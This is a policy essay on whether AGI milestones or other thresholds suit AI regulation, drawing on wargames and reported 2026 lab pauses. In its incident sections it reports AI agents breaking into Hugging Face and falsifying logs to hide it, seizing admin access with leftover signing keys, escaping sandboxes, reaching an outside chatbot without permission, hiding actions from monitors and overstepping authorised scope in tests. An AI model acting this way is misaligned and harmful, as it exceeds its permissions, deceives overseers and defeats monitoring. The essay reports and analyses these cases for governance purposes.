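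Pressure to act quickly can come from a deadline alone. In 2026 Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had language models play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in crises with no fixed end, but escalated much further when the scenario had a deadline. Payne's players were AI models, so this is at best a hint about how people would behave. Other researchers gave a fictional US–China crisis to 214 national security experts and to language models. The two groups agreed on many points, but the models could be more aggressive.

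RAND's Breakwater simulation, from April 2026, examines how beliefs about the timing of AGI affect risk-taking. Timing matters because it determines how many chances a government thinks it has left. If Bloc B expects Bloc A to reach AGI in ten years, it can spend two years negotiating over inspections and still have eight to try something else. If it expects AGI in two years, the same negotiations would use up all its time, and sabotage looks more attractive.

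### How far to trust the games

Avin and colleagues cite some evidence that role-playing can predict decisions. In experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, experts and novices who only imagined themselves in the position of the parties to a conflict were bad at forecasting what those parties would do. Groups that acted out the roles and dealt with each other came much closer to the real decisions. This is a good reason to take the games seriously as evidence about interaction. But Green and his coauthors could compare the predictions with what people had actually done, and nobody can yet do that for an endgame over superintelligence.

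The record of Intelligence Rising is also thin. Gruetzemacher and colleagues rely on three facilitators who designed the game, and had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Accounts of the other 26 depend on memory, and people tend to remember a nuclear war better than an uneventful game. "Quite a few" attacks could mean six games or 20.

Even if no team delayed deployment in any of the 43 games, the true share of games with a delay could be as high as about 7% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval), assuming the games were a random sample. If only the 17 games with written records are counted, it could be as high as 16%. The games are not a random sample of real government decisions, so the uncertainty is larger than these figures suggest.

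Most of the players were already interested in the risks of AI, so they were probably more willing than an ordinary minister to believe that a particular technology in the game could decide the fate of the world, and to attack over it. Their interest could also make them too cooperative. In the game that ended in nuclear war, China's player expected the others to be kind people who cared about safe AI, and deliberately exploited this. The policymaker described by Rendall and colleagues, who dismisses superintelligence as science fiction, would behave differently in both respects.

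Facilitators have also encouraged unusual behaviour. Avin and colleagues advised that actions should be realistic but not too conservative, and that about one in ten should be something the player thought only 10% likely to happen in reality. If four teams each take two actions per round for six rounds, that makes about five unlikely moves in a game. These moves help players discover dangers that a cautious planner would overlook, but they also make the frequency of attacks in the games unreliable as a forecast. The designers also speed up technological progress, partly to make the game more dramatic, and say they warn players about this at the end.

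The most important limit on this evidence comes from the rules of Intelligence Rising, in which reaching the last level usually ends the game. A player who attacks a team one roll away from that level is right to treat the threshold as decisive within the game. The attacks therefore show what people may do once they are convinced that a rival is about to win for good, but they can't show that human-level decision-making AI would give a real country such a victory.

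RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about relations between states in which national leaders have to deal with AGI's development, deployment and integration into their societies. Intelligence Rising usually ends when AGI arrives, so players of a game like Tsunami have more reason to think about trade, alliances and voters after that point.

To test directly whether belief in a final threshold leads players to attack, designers could run the same game with two sets of instructions. Half the groups would be told that the fourth level ends the race, and the other half that it brings a large but temporary advantage. If runners-up attacked in 12 of 20 games under the first instructions and 4 of 20 under the second, a gap that large would rarely arise by chance, and the designers could estimate how many of the attacks came from that belief. They could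 then repeat the comparison with serving officials, and with a facilitator who didn't know which result to expect.

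## What happened when real thresholds were reported crossed

Players of Intelligence Rising know from the rules which technology ends the race, but in 2026 governments had to rely mostly on the AI companies' own reports. Some reports were about thresholds a model had crossed, and others were about accidents. The table lists the main cases that year in which OpenAI or Anthropic held work back, restricted a model or changed its policy on pausing.

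| What was reported in 2026 | Threshold or incident? | What was done | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February: OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time | Threshold | OpenAI released the model with safeguards | OpenAI strengthened the safeguards at each later launch |
| 24 February: Anthropic's new safety policy took effect | Neither; the reason was competition | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate | No end date |
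| July: OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and four other services | Incident | OpenAI paused some training and some research use of its models | Two weeks for models meant for release; the largest run waited until 28 August |
| 7 August: OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra | Threshold | OpenAI halted Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | No single end date; much of the work was still on hold on 18 August |
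| 31 August: Anthropic described its own pauses | Came after incidents | Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused riskier training | Several weeks |
| 1 September: OpenAI rated Astra Critical | Threshold | OpenAI released Astra but limited its strongest cyber abilities to testers | No end date |
| 20 September: an OpenAI model in training reached an outside chatbot | Incident | OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
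| 28 September: GPT-6.1 Astra had overstepped its authority in tests | Neither; internal tests of behaviour | OpenAI shelved the release planned for October | GPT-6.2 Astra followed |

### From High to Critical

OpenAI's first High rating for cybersecurity caused little disruption, and the company released the model. About seven months later, on the night of 6 August, OpenAI's staff concluded that they could not rule out that Astra had reached the next level, Critical. They announced this the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limits on network access and better protection for the model's weights. Software would also monitor Astra's reasoning whenever it acted as an agent.

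By 1 September the evidence was stronger. OpenAI had tested Astra on 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that escaped from a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer. It also turned an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into full control. This is close to the more severe attack that one commentator in July thought the Critical level might require.

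OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning and two days after the Critical rating. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber features first, and other defenders were to get them later through the Daybreak Blue programme. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters would have had to catch the other 8.5%. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to cybersecurity.

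The threshold changed OpenAI's behaviour, since the company delayed parts of Astra's development before Astra was known to have harmed anyone. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided when its safeguards were good enough. For the public, crossing the highest cyber level meant a delay of some weeks and a restricted product.

### The pauses that followed incidents

In July nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They falsified logs to conceal this, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the models hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

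OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each project separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers.

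Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training may have unintentionally encouraged some of the behaviour behind the attack. Before the attack, agents in one training run had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings, and in a separate test, a model from the same family as Astra had found signing keys left behind by earlier agents and used them to give itself administrator access.

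The September incident was much smaller. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) describes a model in training that exploited a weak internet filter to query an outside chatbot without permission while trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and an employee began a review three minutes later. But the expected automatic shutdown did not happen, and stopping the run took about two and a half hours. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert was top priority, they missed that limit by about two hours.

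Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security improvements OpenAI had made after July were not enough. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found ways to escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection. Researchers had given the agents code and hints, so the test was easier than a real escape. OpenAI fixed the flaws and decided to keep its frontier training off the internet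 until it had adequate safeguards, a restriction that has continued after the pause.

Outsiders still had reason to doubt OpenAI's security. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, said on 22 October that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

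Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI did this even though the model had not crossed a new threshold or harmed anyone outside the company. Hong later tested GPT-6.2 Astra on real work, so OpenAI had not held back the whole line.

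### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Semafor reported that in February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, to avoid slowing its development. This makes some sense, because if Anthropic stopped alone and a less careful company carried on, the world might gain little safety and Anthropic would lose its influence over how people build AI. But Anthropic now makes an exception to pausing when it lacks a significant lead, so whether it pauses over a dangerous model depends partly on how far behind its rivals are. A foreign government therefore couldn't predict Anthropic's response just from knowing what the model can do.

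Anthropic had given up a promise to pause at a threshold, but it still paused some work later that year after things went wrong. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

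### Why incidents stopped more work

The broadest pauses of 2026 followed incidents, while threshold crossings mostly led to extra controls on particular models. OpenAI stopped its frontier training for 11 days because of a stray question to a chatbot. The Critical rating came two days before a release.

OpenAI's slowdown in August is harder to classify because the company gave two reasons for it, the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra. It later described the two-week pause as a response to the attack. The 7 August halt followed from the threshold. The largest training run was meant for future versions of Astra, so both reasons probably affected how long it stayed on hold. With so few cases, nearly all from one company, the difference between thresholds and incidents could also be partly due to chance.

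Still, there are good reasons to expect it. A company can dispute whether its model can attack "many" hardened systems, but it can hardly deny that its agents broke into Hugging Face. An incident may also have victims who report it. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A foreign intelligence service can learn about such incidents without spying on the laboratory.

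Another reason is that an incident shows what a model does when it gets the chance, whereas a capability threshold measures only what it can do. OpenAI tested this difference by giving models the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack and checking whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High, tried to do so in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, while Astra, which had the higher rating of Critical, never did.

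A rival that ranked Sol and Astra by ability would have worried more about Astra, although the two models involved in July included Sol but not Astra. OpenAI's result is limited because the company ran the test itself and modelled it on an attack it already knew about. If the reports about GPT-6.1 are right, Astra's good behaviour did not carry over reliably to the next version.

The disadvantage of using incidents as triggers is that they come after the failure. The incident OpenAI learned from, a question to a chatbot, did little harm, but the first serious failure of a more capable model might do much more.

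### What the governments did

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Some members of Congress wanted far more. An article republished by Representative Lieu's office after the August warning about Astra discusses a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Trump continued to oppose what he called "globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

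The United States and China agreed at a summit in Washington in late September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Both countries share these dangers, and Root's game model suggests that shared dangers can make cooperation easier.

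The channel does not yet have a clear threshold of its own. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If OpenAI's 100 or more notifications all concerned such unauthorised access, Triolo's trigger could have produced that many messages to Beijing, while Chan's might have produced hardly any. Too many trivial alerts could lead both governments to ignore the channel, but a very high threshold might leave it untested when a crisis came.

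EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the exchange was still due. Public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, and did not describe a session of the dialogue.

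Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted people involved in any military decisions made with AI. His remark concerns AI's role in advising militaries, not fear of what a rival's laboratory might build, and no written statement after the meeting included it. Xi also called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

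Meanwhile, the rivalry had continued by economic means. On 16 November, a US Commerce Department rule aimed at Chinese companies restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the US also tightened scrutiny of processor exports to several countries. China threatened countermeasures. Chip controls work slowly and don't depend on any particular model reaching a capability threshold, but Beijing can still see them as an attempt to keep China permanently behind.

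Trump's choice of words could make future warnings harder to interpret. He wants people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the White House says Xi agreed, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Beijing said it respected the American wording, but its foreign ministry kept calling the talks an artificial intelligence dialogue. If American officials call every chatbot "super intelligence", a rival will learn very little from an announcement that the United States has built superintelligence.

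### The AGI claims and the competition

Some people said in September that AGI had arrived, mainly because of Astra's test scores. The Spanish newspaper Expansión reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed. Rendall and colleagues cite two earlier articles that made similar claims, one from 2023 saying that AGI was already here and one from 2026 saying that the evidence for human-level AI was clear. The September agreement between Washington and Beijing concerned risks and incidents, and would have made as much sense if nobody had mentioned AGI.

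Other companies kept releasing models. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, while OpenAI's largest training run was on hold. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on the day OpenAI rated Astra Critical, and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, during OpenAI's second pause, though it restricted access at first. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

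These releases illustrate the competitive pressure that Anthropic cited as its reason in February. They also make it less likely that Astra had put OpenAI permanently ahead, since several rivals had strong new models within a month.

### Why no attack came to light

In their accounts of these events, the companies and governments don't report any state attacking a rival's AI project because of a capability threshold. Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres in March were part of a wider war. The accounts don't rule out covert sabotage, which could have gone unreported.

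Thresholds may provoke less than the theory predicts. Comparing RAND's "Cyber Surprise" exercise with China's response to OpenAI's Astra offers some support for this. In the exercise, many players wanted to sabotage China's LING MAO system. Astra was also good at finding flaws in software, and OpenAI announced this publicly, but China's known response was to keep talking. However, the players were also reacting to cyberattacks and a loss of access to Chinese networks, and nothing comparable is known to have happened to China after Astra's release.

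The other reading is that nobody in power believed any threshold crossed so far was decisive. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said the United States was ahead in AI but China remained close enough to believe it could catch up. A government that believes this has much less reason to risk a war. But McGuire is an American observer, and his opinion is not direct evidence of what Chinese leaders think. Their calm isn't independent evidence either, because it is what both readings are meant to explain.

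The absence of a known attack is weak evidence for choosing between them. Suppose someone gives equal odds to two theories. Under the first, a government that believes a rival has crossed a decisive threshold attacks 20% of the time. Under the second, it never attacks. If there was only a 5% chance that Beijing believed this about Astra, the first theory implied a 1% chance of an attack. Seeing no attack should then lower that theory's probability from 50% to about 49.7%. If the chance that Beijing believed it was 80%, seeing no attack should lower the theory's probability to about 46%.

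The second reading seems more likely. Critical cyber abilities could do enormous damage, but they don't by themselves overcome a nuclear deterrent, and OpenAI's competitors were not far behind. Fear of nuclear war could also have prevented an attack, whatever Beijing believed. The record does count against a cruder version of the theory, in which announcing a dramatic new ability is enough to start a conflict.

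AI that can direct AI research is the threshold closest to the theory. METR's November review of Anthropic gave little sign that the company's models had reached it.

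## Whether a single AGI milestone is a sound basis for rules

A law could leave AI companies mostly alone until one of them built AGI, then impose its main duties all at once. Two blocs could sign a similar treaty, with inspections starting the day either side reached AGI. Lawmakers would have only one threshold to agree on, and the public already knows the term "AGI". OpenAI and Microsoft dropped a rule of this kind from their contract, but they had the option of using dates and payments instead. Governments worried about a rival's AI may prefer a rough threshold to none.

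### The argument that AGI changes nothing by itself

In a 2025 essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AGI marks no discontinuity in what AI systems can do or in how they affect the world. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and the bomb soon changed world politics. They expect AGI to be hard to recognise and to have no immediate impact, so a company's declaration of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act.

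People have found AGI hard to recognise. Some said it had arrived in 2023, others when OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, and others after Astra's test scores in September 2026. In January 2026 the novelist Robin Sloan (2026), in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, declared that AGI had been achieved but that nobody would ever know exactly when. A law that took effect when AGI arrived would already have four possible starting dates, spread over about three years. None of these announcements visibly upset the economy or the military balance, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view but also fits the view that all four were premature.

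Their economic argument is about diffusion, the spread of a technology through society. Firms have to build useful products, train workers and reorganise, and governments have to change laws. This took decades for electricity and computing. Even the Industrial Revolution brought average growth of less than 3% a year, and it transformed the world because the growth continued for so long.

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that a country gains little from reaching AGI a few months early. They put Chinese companies at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones in 2025, and thought China's slower adoption of cloud computing and weaker workforce training mattered more. This is a strong argument about economic power, but they note in a footnote that the essay does not analyse military AI. A rival would fear military AI most, and a cyberweapon can do damage without first spreading through an economy.

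They also distinguish capability, the ability to solve a given task, from power, the ability to change the world. People decide how much power an AI system gets when they choose which networks, money and machines it can use. A company could keep a brilliant system in a sealed laboratory or give a mediocre one control of a bank. The distinction is useful, but a system with enough skill at hacking can gain some power by itself. In the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents reached systems that nobody had given them permission to use.

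### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues in *The Myth of AGI* that the concept distorts the governance of digital technology. The project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024) summarises his paper as finding three related fallacies in stories about AI destroying humanity. Two of these are the belief that a machine could have a general intelligence like a person's, and anthropomorphism, or treating machines as if they were human. Mueller also published an article on the same theme, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*.

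Mueller proposes a set of focused rules instead of one big AI law. In an account from Georgia Tech, Tess Malone gives the examples of doctors regulating medical AI and lawyers handling AI and copyright. Such experts would know what errors to look for, and they could begin without waiting for a definition of AGI.

The approach works less well for AI that does AI research, because that field has no equivalent of a medical board. Mueller's objections to general intelligence don't remove this problem, because a system could speed up AI research enormously while being very bad at law and having no desires.

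### How often technology jumps

By March 2018, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, had examined how likely a sudden jump in progress around AGI would be. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* is undated, but a newsletter from that month links to it.

AI Impacts measures the size of an advance by choosing a measure of progress, extending its past trend, and counting how many years of earlier progress the advance delivers at once. If a measure normally rises by two points a year and one invention adds 30, the jump equals 15 years of progress. In AI Impacts' example, a 2007 advance in computer chess equaled a bit over five years.

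AI Impacts found that jumps of more than about ten years' progress were rare. It had verified around five, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and knew of several other probable cases. It did not count a product's first appearance as a jump, since the number of any new product goes from zero to one.

AI Impacts then considered eleven reasons why AGI might be an exception and found none convincing. One reason is that smooth technical progress can cross a threshold in usefulness, as when slightly better boats let people reach the next island. AI Impacts replied that people who foresee a large reward will spend heavily to reach it early, which uses up much of the gain. Another reason is that AI might suddenly become competitive with human workers. But people vary in skill and jobs contain many tasks, so AI should overtake workers gradually.

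This is good evidence against assuming a jump, but it doesn't give a usable probability. The survey was unfinished, and five cases would be 10% of 50 technologies but only 0.1% of 5,000. AI Impacts called the question open.

If METR's 2026 estimate is right and Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one year, it gained one extra year, and did so gradually. AI Impacts was looking for single advances worth ten years of progress.

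### Smooth progress with sudden effects

AI Impacts treats an intelligence explosion separately, because a feedback loop could feel like a jump even if every step were small. So people who want a milestone can accept the whole survey and still expect an abrupt change when AI takes over its own research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* (2026) that a system able to develop its own successor could utterly transform the economy.

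Amdahl's law shows how this could happen, because the work left to people limits the speed of the whole project. Suppose AI does its share of research 20 times as fast as people would. If h is the share left to people, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/20)

| Share of research that AI does | Speed of the whole project |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 |
| 80% | 4.2 times |
| 90% | 6.9 times |
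| 95% | 10.3 times |
| 100% | 20 times |

The first 80 percentage points of automation raise the speed from 1 to 4.2, and the last 20 raise it from 4.2 to 20. Automation could therefore increase steadily while its effects became much larger near the end.

The outcome depends on whether the last share disappears. Kapoor and Narayanan list obstacles that may remain, such as limited computing power, slow collection of real-world data, and researchers' tendency to cluster around popular ideas. AI Impacts adds that feedback loops are common but rarely grow fast enough to dominate. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop in AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

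Even if the effects do become abrupt, they would not justify setting a threshold at AGI, because the important change in this example happens when AI research no longer needs people. Kapoor and Narayanan allow that such a loop might cause sudden effects and want early warning of it, but they say AGI could arrive long before or long after it.

### An arbitrary line can still coordinate people

A threshold can be useful even if nothing special happens when it is crossed. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two of them couldn't communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Neither choice was better than the alternatives, but each stood out, and people expected others to notice it too. Schelling called such choices focal points.

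Suppose Bloc A and Bloc B each have to guess which of ten capability levels the other will treat as the point to stop and negotiate. If both guess at random, they pick the same level 10% of the time. If one level is well known enough that each bloc picks it 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random from the rest, they pick the same level about half the time.

AGI is well known, but a focal point also has to be something both sides can recognise. Two strangers trying to meet can both find Grand Central Station and read a clock. Schelling thought the line between nuclear and conventional weapons worked in a similar way. A small nuclear weapon can do less damage than a large conventional raid, yet "no nuclear weapons" is a limit that both sides can understand and usually check. Bloc A and Bloc B might agree on the term "AGI" but disagree about what counts as reaching it.

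A better basis for rules might be the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, which is crossed when AI systems design their successors without human researchers. Inspectors inside a company could check whether people set the goals and approved the experiments, though this would be much harder for spies outside it.

### Acting before the harm is visible

Some people support a milestone because they fear that governments will otherwise wait for a disaster before they act. Suppose a government needs 12 months after the first serious harm to pass and enforce a rule, and AI capability doubles every four months. By the time the rule takes effect, AI will be eight times as capable as the system that caused the harm.

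Official assessments already struggle to keep up with AI progress. The first *International AI Safety Report*, backed by 30 countries, came out in January 2025. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain why they published an update that October rather than wait a full year. Specialists have been surprised too. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected, according to thezvi, that AI would speed up AI research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

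These are good reasons to act early, but waiting for an AGI milestone could make governments act late. A system might help a terrorist or double the pace of AI research while failing some part of a definition of AGI. In May, METR (2026) similarly criticised Anthropic's February risk assessment for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it automated all of it.

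### Replies, and how the critics' view has changed

Kapoor and Narayanan's essay grew out of a longer one from April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which they consider transformative. Most published replies address this wider claim.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response by oliviahelens, accepts that institutions may adopt AI slowly but argues that this reveals more about institutions than about AI. It also rejects the comparison with electricity, because earlier inventions helped people think and act, while AI can do some of the thinking itself. It cites chess as a warning: Garry Kasparov promoted human-computer teams for years after losing to Deep Blue, but by about 2013 the human no longer helped.

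The same essay says that AI could transform the world slowly and still be unlike any earlier technology. That is a fair objection to calling AI "normal", but it doesn't support basing rules on an AGI milestone, because a slow transformation may have no particular day on which a law should take effect.

Scott Alexander published another reply. He had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and quickly becomes superintelligent, so he was surprised that Kapoor and Narayanan had said so little about self-improvement. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) answered that better technical design can't overcome obstacles outside the system, such as regulation and slow-moving organisations. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.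 They also planned an early warning system to detect when AI agents reach capability thresholds for large real-world effects.

By September 2026, Narayanan had gone further, expecting no sudden change even if AI did every task that people could specify, because people would handle the work between tasks, which is hard to specify. He gave software as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and release new products only moderately faster.

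Narayanan thinks this human bottleneck helps people stay in control. A closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without people, could remove that bottleneck. He calls such a loop a more important and tractable target for regulation than computing power, superintelligence or levels of harm. Narayanan, one of the best-known critics of the AGI milestone, therefore supports a different threshold, based on how a company develops AI.

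Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, supports a similar line. It distinguishes "weak recursion", in which a technology helps people make more of it, as iron tools helped smiths make iron, from "strong recursion", in which the technology plans and builds its own successor. The essay favours laws that keep people in control of AI development but opposes a ban on weak recursion, which also helps companies make AI safer. It finds ample evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and almost none of strong recursion.

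### Where the two sides really disagree

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Kapoor, Narayanan and three people who wrote *AI 2027*. It defines "strong AGI" as systems that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and do nearly everything faster and more cheaply. This definition removes much of the dispute about milestones.

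| Question | Kapoor and Narayanan | *AI 2027* authors | Kind of disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is AI that beats people on many tests a break with the past? | No | No, AI stays normal until roughly the arrival of strong AGI | None, though others call such AI "AGI" |
| Would strong AGI within ten years be a break with the past? | Yes | Yes | None |
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Not soon; people will still be better at many jobs for at least 50 years | Median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Fact |
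| Could a company build it in a laboratory? | No, it would need long experience of the real world | Probably, once AI automates AI research | Mostly fact, but Kapoor and Narayanan also count the system's surroundings as part of AGI |
| Do high scores on tests of AI research show that automation is near? | Only weakly | Some are important evidence | Fact |
| Would a secret, rapid rise in ability be dangerous? | Yes | Yes | None |

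*AI 2027* forecasts continuous progress that becomes very fast, so both sides could agree that progress is continuous and still disagree about how fast it will get. A writer who says AGI is no milestone and one who says it will change everything may be talking about different systems.

In its November review, METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This gives *AI 2027* only limited support in the factual dispute, because METR measured improvement on well-specified tasks and Narayanan expects the bottleneck to be in work that nobody can specify.

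The two sides also agree on several policies that don't depend on when AGI arrives. They want independent audits, whistleblower protections and public reporting of safety incidents. They would keep today's AI from controlling critical systems, including nuclear weapons.

### When naming the line makes it more dangerous

If governments pass laws that treat AGI as a decisive moment, rivals may start to believe it is one. Tech Policy Press' *Most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent* criticizes policymakers for already acting as if AGI were close. In the preventive-war model described earlier, Bloc B attacks once it thinks a leap in Bloc A's power is more than about 44% likely, whether or not the leap is real.

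Suppose Bloc B puts that chance at 30%. Bloc A then passes a law that promises national victory on the day it builds AGI. Bloc B thinks there was an 80% chance of such a law if Bloc A's experts had good reason to expect a leap, and a 40% chance if they were only repeating hype. Bloc B should now raise its estimate to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.46

Bloc A's law has pushed Bloc B past the point of attack without making any AI system more capable.

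The effect depends on what the law commits Bloc A to do when AGI is reached. Bloc B has a reason to wait if Bloc A promises to admit inspectors, but faces a deadline if Bloc A promises to dominate. Bloc B might still infer from an inspection law that Bloc A's experts expect a dramatic leap, but the law would also make that leap harder to exploit.

Governments can avoid adding to the danger by tying rules to particular activities and harms, and by not describing any level of AI as final victory. There is little evidence that this would calm a rival, because the strategy games tested only a threshold that the games' rules made decisive. Avoiding the term "AGI" altogether would not help much, since AI companies already advertise AGI as their goal.

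### Four bases for a rule

Lawmakers could base a rule on a declaration of AGI, thresholds for particular dangers such as cyberattacks, an index of how far AI has automated or accelerated AI research, or incidents such as a break-in by an AI agent. The table gives each option a rating of good, fair or poor.

| Test | One AGI milestone | Several domain thresholds | Index of AI R&D automation | Incident triggers |
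| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear definition | Poor: definitions disagree about which abilities count | Fair: each names a danger, but words like "many" stay vague | Fair: "twice as fast" is clear once everyone accepts a baseline | Good: a law can define unauthorised access, though it needs a scale of severity |
| Measurability | Poor: testers would have to cover most human work | Fair: testers can stage attacks, but results depend on the set-up | Fair: companies have the data, but estimates are wide | Good: break-ins leave logs and damage, if somebody looks |
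| Verifiability by a rival | Poor: a rival can't test an unreleased model | Poor: it can't test the model, and the hardest tests are secret | Poor: the evidence is inside the company | Fair: outside victims can report, but internal incidents stay hidden |
| Early warning | Poor: serious dangers may come before AGI | Good: lawmakers can set a lower level that triggers preparation | Good: the index should rise before people leave the loop | Poor: something has to go wrong first |
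| Proportionate response | Poor: one step has to suit every danger | Good: safeguards can match the danger | Good: duties can grow with the index | Fair: penalties can match the damage, but a small incident may expose a large weakness |
| Resistance to gaming | Poor: a company can time its declaration | Fair: outside tests help, but a company can rewrite its own thresholds | Poor: a company can choose flattering tasks and baselines | Fair: a company can hide an incident, unless the victim notices |

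An AGI milestone would be easier to define and measure if lawmakers adopted a fixed score, such as the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, but even a precise score might not measure what the law is meant to control.

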